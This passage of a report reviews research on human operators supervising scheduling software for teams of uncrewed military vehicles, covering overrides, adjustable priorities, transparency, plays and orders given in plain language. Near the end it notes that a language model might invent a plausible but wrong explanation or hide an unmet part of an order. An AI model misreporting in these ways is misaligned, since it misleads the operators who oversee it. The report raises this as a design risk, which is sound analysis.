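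An operator who made all 18 decisions would not have to examine the automation's schedules, which would free some of the 44 percent, but she would still have to identify targets, answer messages and approve weapon launches. The time these tasks take, added to the time for 18 decisions, can overload someone who could easily manage a few overrides in the same mission.

An override could take more than 20 seconds, because the operator may want to watch the vehicle afterward to see whether she was right, and the scheduler may have to change other assignments to accommodate her. Participants in the MIT experiments were not equally busy, and someone already close to the limit can't handle even one extra decision at the wrong moment. The figure of seven is only meant to show that the workload argument against full vehicle-level control does not necessarily apply to occasional overrides.

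Clare checked his simulation against data from an urban search and rescue experiment in which operators of several robots also steered individual robots by hand. The benefit of steering more often diminished at very high rates, which he attributes to overload. Steering demands more of operators than choosing a vehicle does, so if moderate steering can be worthwhile, occasionally choosing a vehicle might be too.

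An override takes time, and it improves the mission only if the operator has information the scheduler lacks or notices a schedule that the algorithm should have improved. The experiments with OPS-USERS suggest that this is most likely in searching, where people noticed neglected areas and recognized when to return to one. An operator who sends the helicopter to the gray corner because it has been neglected or needs another visit is using the same judgment that helped the nine participants find more targets. But if she takes an aircraft off a target it is tracking because the aircraft's next move looks odd, she is interfering with tracking, where human guidance brought no measurable improvement.

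## Does showing or adjusting the scheduler's variables reduce the demand?

Designers can respond to operators' complaints without letting them choose vehicles, either by letting them adjust what the scheduler optimizes or by showing them more of the reasons behind a schedule. In the 2010 MIT experiment, operators who could choose any combination of priorities were more confident, but at least six of the 20 participants with adjustable priorities still asked to assign vehicles. Experiments on showing the reasons have mostly measured trust and performance, not whether operators still want to assign vehicles.

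### What priorities can and cannot change

Operators of OPS-USERS used a panel of plan priorities to change the weights in the objective function. According to Clare and colleagues, selected priorities had a weight of 1.0 and the others 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 unless selected, so that the software would not plan attacks without permission. The researchers only let operators turn each priority on or off because people who adjust a number often stay too close to its starting value, as participants later did with the dial for replanning prompts.

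Suppose the scheduler multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. Here are three hypothetical schedules, with 1 as the best possible result for each priority:

| Schedule | Target tracking | Area coverage | Score with only tracking selected | Score with both selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.915 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.635 | 1.3 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.530 | 1.1 |

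An operator who selects only tracking gets schedule X, and if she adds area coverage she gets Y. No setting gives her Z, because Y is better than Z on both. If Z is the schedule that sends the helicopter to the gray corner, she can't send it there by changing these priorities.

In the two-aircraft example, too, no positive weights for the two tasks would rank the operator's preferred plan first, because the scheduler's plan reaches both tasks sooner. Changing the weights also doesn't help her when B's camera is faulty and she is right to want a different plan. Giving both tasks to A means reaching T1 later and T2 no sooner, and the formula has no term for the camera. A heavy penalty for distance might keep B where it is, but it would also restrict the movement of the rest of the team.

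Adjustable weights therefore suit an operator who wants to change the scheduler's goals, but are a poor tool for changing one vehicle's task.

### The experiment with adjustable priorities

Clare and colleagues divided their 30 participants into three groups of ten. The fixed group used the original objective function and had no panel. The one-priority group could select one of the five priorities at a time, and the combination group could select any combination of them.

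In one of each participant's two missions, the rules of engagement stayed the same throughout: track all targets found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other they changed every five minutes:

- **Minutes 0–5:** Cover as much area as possible. Tracking has low priority, and attacks are forbidden.
- **Minutes 5–10:** Search the southeast and southwest quadrants, then track known targets. Attacks are still forbidden.
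- **Minutes 10–15:** Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
- **Minutes 15–20:** Destroy all hostile targets.

The table below shows each group's averages from Clare's 2010 thesis. Each cell gives the value for the mission with constant rules before the slash and the mission with changing rules after it.

| Measure | Fixed | One priority | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
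| Area covered (%) | 60.6 / 59.5 | 62.0 / 61.1 | 64.3 / 62.7 |
| Targets found (%) | 72 / 90 | 87 / 91 | 84 / 89 |
| Time found targets stayed tracked (%) | 89.5 / 87.5 | 84.8 / 85.0 | 91.1 / 88.5 |
| Chat questions answered correctly (%) | 80 / 70 | 75 / 85 | 95 / 95 |
| Unknown targets identified correctly (%) | 40.0 / 46.7 | 62.5 / 76.7 | 65.0 / 90.0 |
| Time busy (%) | 40.1 / 44.9 | 42.8 / 45.8 | 38.5 / 40.8 |
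| Rating of own performance (1–5) | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 |
| Rating of own confidence (1–5) | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.2 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, which included the number of hostile targets destroyed. But with groups of only ten, the study could have missed a useful benefit. With constant rules, the combination group covered 3.7 percentage points more area than the fixed group. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about 6 points less to 14 points more.

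The fixed group also found noticeably fewer targets when the rules stayed constant. The published test combined both missions and found no significant difference (p = 0.165), but all three groups found about 90 percent of the targets when the rules changed, which left little room for a difference. A rough comparison of the fixed and one-priority groups in the constant-rules mission gives p ≈ 0.005. This result is tentative because it compares only the two groups that differed most.

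The combination group had better situational awareness, measured by how accurately participants answered chat questions and how well they used intelligence to identify unknown targets. Setting priorities did not make participants measurably busier. Near the end of the mission with changing rules, the combination group took 6.2 seconds on average to answer a chat question, compared with 11.5 seconds for the fixed group.

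Participants who could combine priorities also rated their own performance and confidence higher than either of the other groups did, but satisfaction with the scheduler's plans did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.254).

### Why a single priority caused trouble

Members of the one-priority group changed their selection an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times in the combination group. They made at least one change in 67 percent of their visits to the schedule comparison screen, compared with 36 percent for the combination group.

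The changing rules help explain this. Between minutes 10 and 15, the rules listed three goals in order of importance, and an operator limited to one selection at a time had to switch between them to pursue all three. Some members of the group complained about this restriction.

A single priority worked well when there was a single goal. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing rules, the one-priority group found 7.0 of the ten targets on average. The fixed group found 5.8 and the combination group 5.9.

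The same group committed the only three rule violations, destroying hostile targets while attacks were forbidden. With the panel, the software planned an attack only if the operator had selected that priority, and she still had to approve the launch. Clare couldn't tell whether the cause was inexperience, too little training, the design or the frequent switching. Chance is also a possible explanation, because three violators picked at random from the 30 participants would all be in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

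Clare found that participants who made more switches over a whole mission covered more area, but those who made more switches per visit to the comparison screen covered less. He suggests that those who made fewer switches per visit had more time to watch the map.

### How much of the result holds up

Clare ran about 36 statistical tests. On average, about two would come out significant even if the interfaces and missions made no difference. He therefore also lists the results that pass a stricter threshold of p = 0.0014, which keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests below 5 percent.

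That list includes the combination group's higher ratings of performance and confidence, compared with the fixed group's, and the larger number of changes in the one-priority group. The other two surviving results concern the difference between the missions. The improvements in situational awareness and the one-priority group's early lead in finding targets are not on the list.

Even the ratings are less certain than they look, because the tests counted each participant's two ratings as separate observations. If the second rating added no information, rough t-tests would give p ≈ 0.005 for performance and p ≈ 0.03 for confidence. The preference for combining priorities is probably real, but neither p-value would meet the stricter threshold.

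The difference in chat accuracy is also based on very few answers. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with two questions per mission, which would mean that the combination group answered 38 of 40 questions correctly and the fixed group answered 30 of 40.

A flaw in the interface put the fixed group at a further disadvantage. During the first ten minutes of the mission with changing rules, the scheduler kept proposing attacks that the rules forbade. People in this group had no panel to stop the proposals, so they had to refuse each one with a button that also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten pressed the button at least once, and many did not correct the label later.

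Clare excluded the fixed group's results for destroyed targets from that mission, but the flaw may also have lowered the group's score for identifying unknown targets. The group also took 21.8 seconds to answer a chat question just before the fourth minute, compared with about 9 seconds in the other groups, possibly because some members were busy refusing attacks.

The flaw can't fully explain the results, because the fixed group also identified fewer targets and rated itself lower when the rules stayed constant. But the mission with changing rules was bound to favor people who could change the priorities, as Clare acknowledges.

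### Who still asked to assign vehicles

Sixteen of the 30 participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles themselves. Neither Clare's thesis nor the article breaks this number down by group, but the fixed group had only ten members, so at least six of the 16 must have been among the 20 people (30 percent) who had the panel for adjusting priorities. If the panel had no effect on whether people wanted to assign vehicles, about 11 of those 20 would be expected to say so.

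The panel may therefore have reduced the demand considerably or not at all, but it did not eliminate it. Counting the original comments by group would reveal a statistically significant difference only if the split were as extreme as nine of the ten people in the fixed group asking and only seven of the other 20. An experiment would need roughly 50 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall by half, from 53 to about 27 percent.

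The comments that Clare and colleagues quote by group suggest that the panel did not resolve an important complaint. One participant in the combination group, which had the most control over priorities, felt that a lot was hidden and had to "trick" the scheduler. Another, in the one-priority group, saw idle vehicles while tasks went unassigned.

Clare and colleagues think that adjustable priorities made the scheduler more transparent. The panel did this somewhat by showing which goals counted. An operator could see that fuel efficiency was turned on, but not that the helicopter was about to run out of fuel. Clare and colleagues also observed that participants lost trust when a plan didn't seem logical, whatever its actual quality.

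They suggest studying whether more training and information about the scheduler would help. Their participants had only brief training and knew little about the algorithm. People who understood its refueling rules might accept more of its schedules without any new controls, although they would still have to apply those rules during a mission.

### Adjusting weights before a mission

Operators may benefit more from adjustable weights when they have time to experiment, as the six participants in the study by Forest and coworkers did. The participants gave their highest rating to the interface that offered them the most control, although it did not produce the best plans by the stated criteria.

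Thomer (2007), whose thesis Clare and colleagues cite for those ratings, designed controls and displays to help people judge how far to trust a planning algorithm. Participants used the algorithm to plan routes for military aircraft attacking enemy targets. The design significantly affected their trust and, in some cases, the quality of their final plans. But Thomer concluded that even with this design, participants needed more information about the algorithm, its search and its solutions to judge it properly.

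In a study described in Clare's thesis, Bruni and Cummings tested interfaces for assigning Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. One interface let planners choose and rank criteria, which changed the weights in the objective function, and then correct the resulting plan by hand. Planners needed significantly fewer steps with this interface than with a more manual method, and their plans were not significantly better or worse. Because they could still assign missiles themselves, it is unclear whether ranking criteria alone would have satisfied them.

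In all this work, people planned in advance, without the time pressure of a mission under way.

### Showing the reasons for a plan

Transparency is how much the interface shows about what the scheduler is doing, why, and the expected result. It can only help an operator decide whether to accept the schedule, because unlike adjustable weights, it doesn't change the schedule.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants gave orders to a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. Software recommended a preferred plan and an alternative for every mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

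The software's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted, so a participant who always followed it would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. To do better, participants had to recognize when the software's reasoning no longer fit the situation, much like an operator who knows that a camera is broken.

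With greater transparency, operators performed better, trusted the software more, and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times did not increase. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed decisions, so a designer can't assume that every additional display will avoid those effects.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust grew as the interface showed more, but did not grow further when it also showed information about uncertainty. That information may still be useful. If a schedule depends on a poor estimate of where a target is going, the operator should know that, even if knowing it does not increase her trust.

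In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) examined the same question with participants who managed a mixed team of vehicles to defend a base. The researchers looked at performance, response time, workload and whether participants' trust matched the quality of the software's advice.

These measures are sensible, but none of them shows whether participants wanted to assign vehicles themselves. A participant could trust the software more, make better decisions and still want to be the one who assigns the helicopter. The participants in the 2016 experiment also gave the vehicles their orders and had an alternative plan to fall back on, so they probably had less reason to feel shut out than the MIT participants, whose interface proposed only one new schedule at a time.

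The results support transparency for operators who object because they have overlooked something. If the screen had shown that aircraft A needed 15 minutes of fuel and had 12, the operator in the two-aircraft example would have had no reason to send it directly to T1. The results provide less evidence about operators who disagree with the scheduler's goals or who value making the decision themselves. A better explanation may only show them more clearly what they disagree with.

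### When more information creates too much trust

What the interface shows matters. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018) tested this with software that planned routes and appointments for electricians. The task is similar to scheduling uncrewed vehicles, since both involve deciding which worker or vehicle goes where and in what order.

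In their first study, participants rated their trust in two versions of the software. One found nearly optimal plans, while the researchers had built the other to produce plans that were 30 percent worse. Some participants also saw interim plans and their scores as the software worked toward its final answer. Researchers had previously recommended this kind of display for building trust.

Seeing the interim plans significantly increased trust in the poor version, but not in the good one. Participants trusted the poor version more than was warranted. A plausible reason is that the display showed steady improvement but not how much better the plan could still become.

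The same could happen with the small graph of plan scores in OPS-USERS. If both schedules neglected the southeastern corner, a rising score might reassure an operator but would not help her notice the problem.

Liu and colleagues point out that people find it hard to tell whether a plan is the best one, but can readily tell which of two plans is better if the objective is clear. This supports showing the operator how the scheduler's plan compares with the one she had in mind.

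### Answering "why not the helicopter?"

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why did you choose this instead of that?" For a schedule, the software can compute the answer with the scheduler it already has:

1. The operator names the assignment she expected, such as aircraft A for task T1.
2. The software adds this assignment as a constraint and solves the whole problem again. The other vehicles can change their tasks to make the best of it.
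3. If it finds a schedule, it compares the score with that of the original schedule and reports what the team would gain or lose on each task.
4. If no schedule is possible, it finds out which constraints are responsible and reports those.

Let s\* be the schedule that the scheduler proposed and s′ the best schedule that includes the operator's assignment. The cost of her choice is

cost = f(s\*) − f(s′)

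where f is the objective function. In the two-aircraft example, the cost of giving T1 to A is about 19 points, of which the team loses 11 on T1 and 8 on T2. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because it tells the operator that both tasks would start later.

The answer also depends on exactly what she asks. If she asks for A to do T1, the software finds a schedule in which A refuels first. If she asks for A to fly to T1 immediately, no schedule is possible, because A would run out of fuel before it got back. An interface that answered only the first question might leave her wondering why A couldn't go there immediately.

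To find the constraints responsible for a refusal, the software can remove constraints one at a time, checking after each removal whether a schedule has become possible. If so, it puts the constraint back. Otherwise it leaves the constraint out, because the refusal can be explained without it. The remaining constraints together rule out the assignment, and removing any one of them would make a schedule possible.

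Suppose an aircraft also had to reach T1 by minute 12. Aircraft A could arrive in time without refueling, but it would not have enough fuel to return. If it refueled first, it would arrive at minute 14. The explanation should therefore name both the fuel limit and the deadline. If the operator's screen showed only "not enough fuel", she might not think to ask the commander for two more minutes.

The "what if" query in OPS-USERS let operators ask about tasks but not about particular vehicles, and it didn't explain why a task was refused. Clare recommended telling the operator whether the problem was vehicle availability, travel time, refueling or task duration.

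Computing time should be manageable for a small team. The scheduler in the simulator took less than a second to plan ten tasks for four vehicles, so it could have checked the three other vehicles for a disputed task in about three seconds. Checking every alternative for all ten tasks would take 30 runs. That might be too slow to repeat throughout a mission with moving targets, but an operator would normally ask about only one assignment. Finding which constraints caused a refusal takes additional runs, and more constraints require more runs.

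The calculation can also expose a mistake by the scheduler. Forcing an assignment can't raise the team's total if the scheduler is optimal, but it can with the greedy algorithm in OPS-USERS. In the example of the idle boat, forcing the helicopter to go inland would raise the total from 10 to 18 points. The software could then offer the operator the better schedule.

### Did trying alternatives improve people's judgment?

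The second study by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing this idea. They added a third version of the routing software, whose plans were 15 percent worse than the best version's. Participants could only look at the plans in one condition, could change them by hand in another, and could make a change and have the software solve the problem again in a third.

When participants could change the plans, they judged the quality of the three versions more accurately, and their trust better matched that quality. In the first study, by contrast, the interim plans had mainly increased trust in the poor version. People who change a good plan will usually see the result get worse, but they can more easily improve a poor one.

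This is encouraging for contrastive explanations, but the participants received no explanations in words and made the changes themselves. Since a route plan determines who visits which customer, changing it can amount to direct assignment, which is what the MIT participants wanted. The study therefore can't show whether operators would be satisfied if they could ask about a different assignment but not choose it. It also examined trust, not the wish for more control.

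Planning electricians' appointments allows more time for trial and error than following a hostile boat. An operator of uncrewed vehicles would probably have time for a few such questions per mission, but each answer would take attention away from the map.

A contrastive explanation can also be wrong because the scheduler lacks information. If B's camera is faulty and the fault is missing from the scheduler's data, the software will report a loss for giving both tasks to A, although the change would actually improve the mission. An operator who is unsure of herself could easily accept the reported loss because it is a precise number. The explanation should therefore list its assumptions, for example that both cameras work perfectly, so that she can spot the one that is wrong.

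The operator then needs a way to act on what she knows. If the software has already computed a schedule in which vehicle A does both tasks, adding one button is enough to let her accept it. The explanation then becomes a form of vehicle-level control.

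## Can one interface offer both kinds of control?

One interface can offer both kinds of control by letting the operator name a vehicle in some orders and leave the choice open in others. Engineers have built such interfaces since the early 2000s, and people have performed well with them in experiments. But the experiments tested each interface as a whole, so they give little information about how often operators choose the vehicle when they can.

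### Calling a play

A quarterback in American football calls a play by name, and his teammates know their parts without being told individually where to run. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) applied this idea to uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, each uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it in flight. DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more aircraft.

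The Playbook interface relies on a model of tasks that the operator and the planning software share. The model is a tree with the whole mission at the top and the types of mission below it. A ground attack, for example, always consists of flying to the target, attacking it and flying home. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses, for which the tree lists three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an additional attack. The tree also records the order of tasks, with takeoff first.

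A play is the name of a task partway down the tree. When an operator calls a play, she allows the software to carry out that task with any permitted combination of the smaller tasks below it. She can also make some of those choices herself and require or forbid a particular aircraft. The planner fills in the rest and must either follow her instructions or report why no plan can satisfy them.

In this design, operators use the same command for goal-level and vehicle-level control, adding more detail to control a particular vehicle. They can choose an aircraft without switching off the scheduler.

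The operator also shouldn't decide every detail in advance. Miller and colleagues describe a plan that sets an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at a precise fraction of a second. Nobody can know that far ahead which flap setting the aircraft will need, so the plan would be out of date before takeoff. Designers therefore have to decide the lowest level at which a person would want to give orders. That might be an aircraft's speed in one application and only its destination in another, and choosing which vehicle to use is a much higher-level decision than either.

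### One order at three levels of detail

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a play called "Airfield Denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. The operator can hand the plan over to the software at several points:

| Level of detail | The operator specifies | The planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The play, the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point | Everything else, including the aircraft and their routes |
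| With chosen aircraft | The same, plus the aircraft | The routes and the remaining tasks |
| Detailed | The same, plus how the aircraft approach the target, such as in formation or dispersed, with altitude limits and waypoints | Whatever she has left open |

The brief version takes as few as five selections. The operator chooses aircraft by moving them from a list of those available into a separate area of the screen. When she has specified as much as she wants, she presses a button labeled "Finish Plan". If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner alerts her.

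With a menu like this in OPS-USERS, the operator who wanted to search the gray corner could have specified the helicopter in her request. She would have left the vehicle field empty for a search that any vehicle could do.

How much an operator specifies would depend on how much time she has and how much she trusts the planner. Miller and colleagues also expected it to depend on rank. A lieutenant colonel with many aircraft might give only general orders, while a captain might want to check every detail. In flight, a pilot might just tell an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoiter" an area, which is quick but leaves the path and speed to the wingman.

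The prototype was for planning on the ground before a mission, and Miller and colleagues had not yet tested its benefits with users. They expected it to improve performance and awareness, based on earlier research on delegation.

### Plays and direct orders in RoboFlag

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested an interface of this type in a simulation called RoboFlag. Participants supervised up to eight robots that tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the condition, they could call automated plays, direct robots by setting waypoints on the map, or do both. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the flexible interface improved performance.

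Combining plays with waypoints is closer to what the MIT participants wanted than the 2014 comparison between a task list and individual control. An operator with both can leave most of the work to the plays and still redirect a robot when the opponent does something unexpected. However, operators use waypoints to control where a robot goes, while the MIT participants wanted to decide which vehicle should do a task and were mostly content to let it find its own way.

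A computer simulation of operators with four or eight robots compared workload across eight interfaces. Workload was generally higher when operators could use only waypoints than when they could call plays. The exception was an interface for sending all the robots to a waypoint together, which had a relatively low workload. Part of the reduction in workload may therefore come from commanding several robots at once, whether or not the software plans anything for them.

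Workload was also high with an interface called "Select-Select", particularly with eight robots. The name suggests that operators had to make two choices before giving an order, which would explain the extra work. If so, flexibility itself adds work, because operators have to spend time deciding how to give each order.

These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how long each action takes. The simulation's tests used about 16,000 runs, enough that even a trivial difference could be statistically significant. But the results closely matched those of an experiment with people, which makes them more credible.

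An operator also needs time to switch between watching the whole team and managing a single vehicle. To choose a vehicle, she has to stop watching the team and check one aircraft's position, fuel and current task. Afterward, she has to find out what has changed elsewhere.

Suppose this takes five seconds each way. An override that would take 20 seconds then takes her 30, and the successful participants in the 2011 article would have had time for five overrides instead of seven. An interface can reduce this extra time by letting her choose the vehicle on the same map where she watches the team.

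### When no play fits

Clare and colleagues object that plays may be too limiting. This is a fair criticism of the 2002 prototype, which offered three types of mission and no way to create another. Miller and colleagues had intended to let operators define new plays but had not implemented that feature.

This objection is weaker against the general idea. A play in their design is a range of possible plans, and the operator can change its parts or combine it with other plays. If she wants two aircraft to relieve each other above a bridge, she might be able to build that from smaller tasks. But building it takes time, and a tank that is about to cross the bridge may be across before she finishes.

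Young and Kott (2016) describe a faster option in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, where the operator starts with a play and then gives a single robot a new task if circumstances require it. The operator can also go through the tasks in a play and decide which ones to control herself.

In one example, a platoon has cleared a building and wants to move on. It leaves three to five small robots and some stationary sensors behind to guard the building. The person in charge of the robots is probably a soldier who is still fighting and has little attention to spare.

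Suppose each robot patrols one floor and the soldier sends the robot on the second floor to check a noise at the back door. The second floor is now unguarded. She could reassign the other robots herself, but the play was supposed to save her that work. It would be better if the software treated her order as fixed and reorganized the patrols around it.

Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same combination in the field, where commanders choose a play for the swarm and can make minor adjustments to it.

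### What operators did with IMPACT

The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory led development of a more elaborate interface, IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), which one operator uses to defend a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) explains that an operator could request air surveillance of a building. Software then recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and other factors, and plans a route around no-fly zones. It also monitors progress and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late.

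The operator can choose the vehicle herself or let the software choose it. She can also enter conditions the software may not know about, such as poor visibility, that affect which vehicle and sensor are suitable. If none of this is enough, she can build a play from scratch or control a vehicle's movements manually.

An experiment published in 2017 compared IMPACT with a control station that had no plays. Eight people with military experience, six of whom had flown uncrewed aircraft, supervised 12 vehicles in four one-hour missions, two with each system. They performed better with IMPACT on several measures, needed fewer mouse clicks and rated it easier to use.

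These participants were much closer to real operators than the students at MIT, and they trained for a whole day. But there were only eight of them. The two systems also differed in many ways, so the experiment supports IMPACT as a whole but can't show how much the option to choose a vehicle contributed.

The eight operators called a total of 388 plays in 16 hours of missions with IMPACT, or about one every two and a half minutes. The most popular way to call a play was a circular menu on the map, which seven of them used. Clicking on a place showed the plays available there, while clicking on a vehicle showed only the plays that vehicle could carry out.

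The menu let the operator start with either the goal, by clicking on a place, or the vehicle, by clicking on it. Separate counts of these two kinds of click would be some of the best available evidence on how much operators want vehicle-level control, but the published figures combine them. Even separate counts would not show how often operators clicked on a place and then replaced the vehicle that the software recommended.

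The operators also called plays in different ways. Two mainly used a list of tasks, and three others mostly used a panel with all the plays. Evidently, people who prefer to think about tasks and people who prefer to think about vehicles could use the same system, although the figures don't show that preference caused these differences.

Operators who can choose vehicles also need to see what each one is already doing. Frost and colleagues report on 24 people who used IMPACT's task list while working with a human or a software teammate. Participants rated the list well overall, giving its look and feel 4.4 out of 5. But they wanted a clearer link between each task and the plays that served it, and they wanted to see whether a task was complete without opening another window. The redesigned version uses the same color for a task and its plays on every display.

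If a helicopter and its unfinished search had the same color, an operator about to reassign the helicopter could see at a glance which task the change would disrupt.

### Three ways to enter an override

When an operator drags the helicopter onto a task, the scheduler has to represent that decision mathematically. Designers can make the assignment a hard constraint, give it a bonus in the objective function, or lock the vehicle to the task until a given time or event. All three can look the same to the operator, but they behave differently when the situation changes.

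Let x(s) be 1 if schedule s gives task T1 to aircraft A, and 0 if it doesn't. The objective function is f(s), as before. With a hard constraint, the scheduler looks for the schedule that will

maximize f(s), with x(s) = 1

With a bonus of b points, it looks for the one that will

maximize f(s) + b · x(s)

A lock is a hard constraint that the software removes at a set time or after a set event.

#### A hard constraint can leave no schedule

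If the software treats an operator's order as a hard constraint, any schedule it finds will follow that order. But it may find no schedule at all, especially after several orders that were all reasonable when the operator gave them.

In the two-aircraft example, suppose she orders A to do T2 before anything else. A can do this, because it can reach T2 in two minutes. She also orders A to reach T1 by minute 15, which is possible by itself because A can refuel and arrive at minute 14. But if A does T2 first, it can't reach T1 until minute 18, so no schedule satisfies both orders.

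The software should then name both orders and let her decide which one to change. While she decides, it should keep planning for the rest of the team, and the other vehicles can continue with the last valid schedule.

She should not be able to cancel a safety limit accidentally by giving an order. In Playbook, the planner has to work within both her instructions and the known limits, so it would report any conflict between them. If the landing strip missing from its map makes the flight safe, she should have to enter it or explicitly accept the violation.

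#### A bonus can be too small to matter

With a bonus, the scheduler can still find a schedule when it can't meet the operator's request, but it may also leave a feasible request unmet. An optimal scheduler gives T1 to A only if the bonus is larger than the points lost by doing so. In the example, that loss is about 19 points, so a bonus of 10 would change nothing and B would still go to T1.

A bonus of 20 would be enough, but only for this mission. If T1 were worth 200 points instead of 100, using A would lower the score by about 30 points, and the same bonus would no longer make the scheduler choose A. A fixed bonus is therefore most likely to fail with important targets, where the operator may care most about her choice.

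The result also depends on the algorithm. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, A would add the bonus to its bid for T1. A normally bids 48.8 and B bids 59.9, so a bonus of 12 would win A the task, and B would then outbid A for T2. An optimal scheduler with the same bonus would still send B to T1. Designers therefore can't assume that a bonus will have the same effect after a software update.

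A bonus suits a mild preference, such as using the helicopter if it makes little difference. The interface could let the operator state how much of the team's score she is willing to give up, for example 5 percent. The software would follow her request up to that limit and alert her when following it would lower the score further. Such a limit is easier to understand than a bonus expressed in points.

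#### A lock can outlast its purpose

A lock prevents the scheduler from reassigning the helicopter a few seconds after the operator has assigned it. Without a lock, a scheduler that keeps recalculating could return to its original choice on the next run, because the factors behind that choice would be the same.

The operator may then forget about the lock. Suppose the helicopter has finished searching the corner but remains locked there. A new target worth 100 points appears three minutes away from it and 12 minutes away from the nearest free vehicle. If the target loses 5 percent of its remaining value per minute, the team gets 54 points instead of 86. The operator might well blame the scheduler for sending such a distant vehicle, even though her own order kept the helicopter from going.

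A time limit prevents this but can end the lock too early. If the limit is eight minutes and the search takes nine, the scheduler may reassign the helicopter a minute before it finishes. Ending the lock when the search is complete avoids that problem, but then the lock never ends if the helicopter can't finish. The safest option is probably to use both and warn the operator when the time is nearly up, so that she can extend it with one click.

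Frost and colleagues planned to explore something similar for teams with several operators. One operator could ask to borrow another's vehicle for a set time or a specific task, so the owner would know when to expect it back. A scheduler needs the same information about a vehicle that someone has locked.

#### What to show before the operator confirms

The screen should show more than the vehicle she has chosen, and the most important information depends on how the order enters the scheduler:

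| Form of the order | What can go wrong | What the screen should show before she confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No schedule satisfies all the orders | Which orders or limits conflict, and which of them she can change |
| Bonus | The scheduler ignores the request | Whether the new schedule uses her vehicle, and what it would cost if not |
| Lock | The vehicle stays unavailable after its task | When the lock ends, and which tasks have to wait until then |

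In each case, the map should also show which other vehicles would change tasks. An operator who moves the helicopter might accept a lower score but not losing sight of the tank it was following.

Unconfirmed orders have to look different from active ones. IMPACT's map showed a play's route as a dashed line while the operator was still preparing it and as a solid line once it was under way. Even so, two operators in the 2017 experiment called plays by voice, didn't confirm them immediately, and moved on to other plays. They took more than 14 minutes on average to complete the calls. The interface should probably alert the operator to any order still unconfirmed after a minute.

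### Giving orders in ordinary language

An operator may find it easier to type or say an order than to build it from menus. In January 2026, the U.S. Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns such orders into tasks for several vehicles, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. Frank Donovan, the general in charge of the Defense Autonomous Weapons Group, wanted people to be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language.

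The prize shows demand for the technology, but it does not show that operators make better decisions with it. To find out whether the technology reduces operators' wish to choose vehicles, researchers would need to let the same people give some orders to the team and others to individual vehicles, then compare the results with those from ordinary menus.

A language model could translate the operator's sentence into a task, a place, a time limit and, if she named one, a vehicle for the scheduler. The scheduler would still check the fuel and calculate the schedule, because a language model can write a convincing plan that the vehicles cannot carry out.

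The translation also has to capture how firm the operator's instruction is. "Send the helicopter" sounds like a hard constraint. "Use the helicopter if you can" is a preference, which suits a bonus. "Keep the helicopter there until the boat arrives" is a lock that ends when the boat arrives. If the software confuses these, she may not notice at first, because all three can produce the same schedule. The difference may appear only ten minutes later, when a new target turns up and the helicopter either leaves the corner or stays.

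Before the operator confirms an order, the interface should show it in structured form, for example "Helicopter, required, search southeast corner, until complete". She can correct a wrong entry much faster than she can work out from the vehicles' behavior what the software misunderstood.

Some misunderstandings are about location. Young and Kott give the example of a person who tells a group of robots to watch "a shed in the back". The robots may be unable to identify the shed even on a detailed map, or they may not have mapped that area yet. The software could mark its best guess on the map for her to confirm. Clicking on the map would often be quicker than describing the place in words.

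Speech adds another source of error. In the 2017 experiment, IMPACT's speech recognition got about 23 percent of words wrong even in phrases it was designed to understand. If the errors were independent, only about a quarter of five-word orders would have been recognized without a mistake. Operators used speech for just three of the 388 plays and the mouse for the rest.

Yet they mostly chose speech when they needed information from the software, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. This makes sense, because a misheard order can send a vehicle to the wrong place, while a misheard question wastes only a few seconds. Speech recognition has improved considerably since then, and operators might now use it for more of their orders. But the experiment also suggests using language models less ambitiously, to help an operator compare vehicles before she chooses one with the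 mouse.

When the software can't follow an order, the reason it gives should come from the scheduler's calculations. A language model may put that reason into words but should not make one up, because a plausible but wrong explanation would mislead the operator more than a refusal with no explanation.

Orders that the software can follow only in part need the most care. If the operator asks for the helicopter to search the corner within five minutes and only the fixed-wing aircraft can get there in time, either the vehicle or the deadline has to change. A reply such as "Search scheduled" would be true but would hide that change. The software should report which part of the order it can't meet and wait for her decision. If it accepts the order and the helicopter later falls behind, it should alert her while she still has time to send another vehicle.

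## What have teams running real vehicles chosen?

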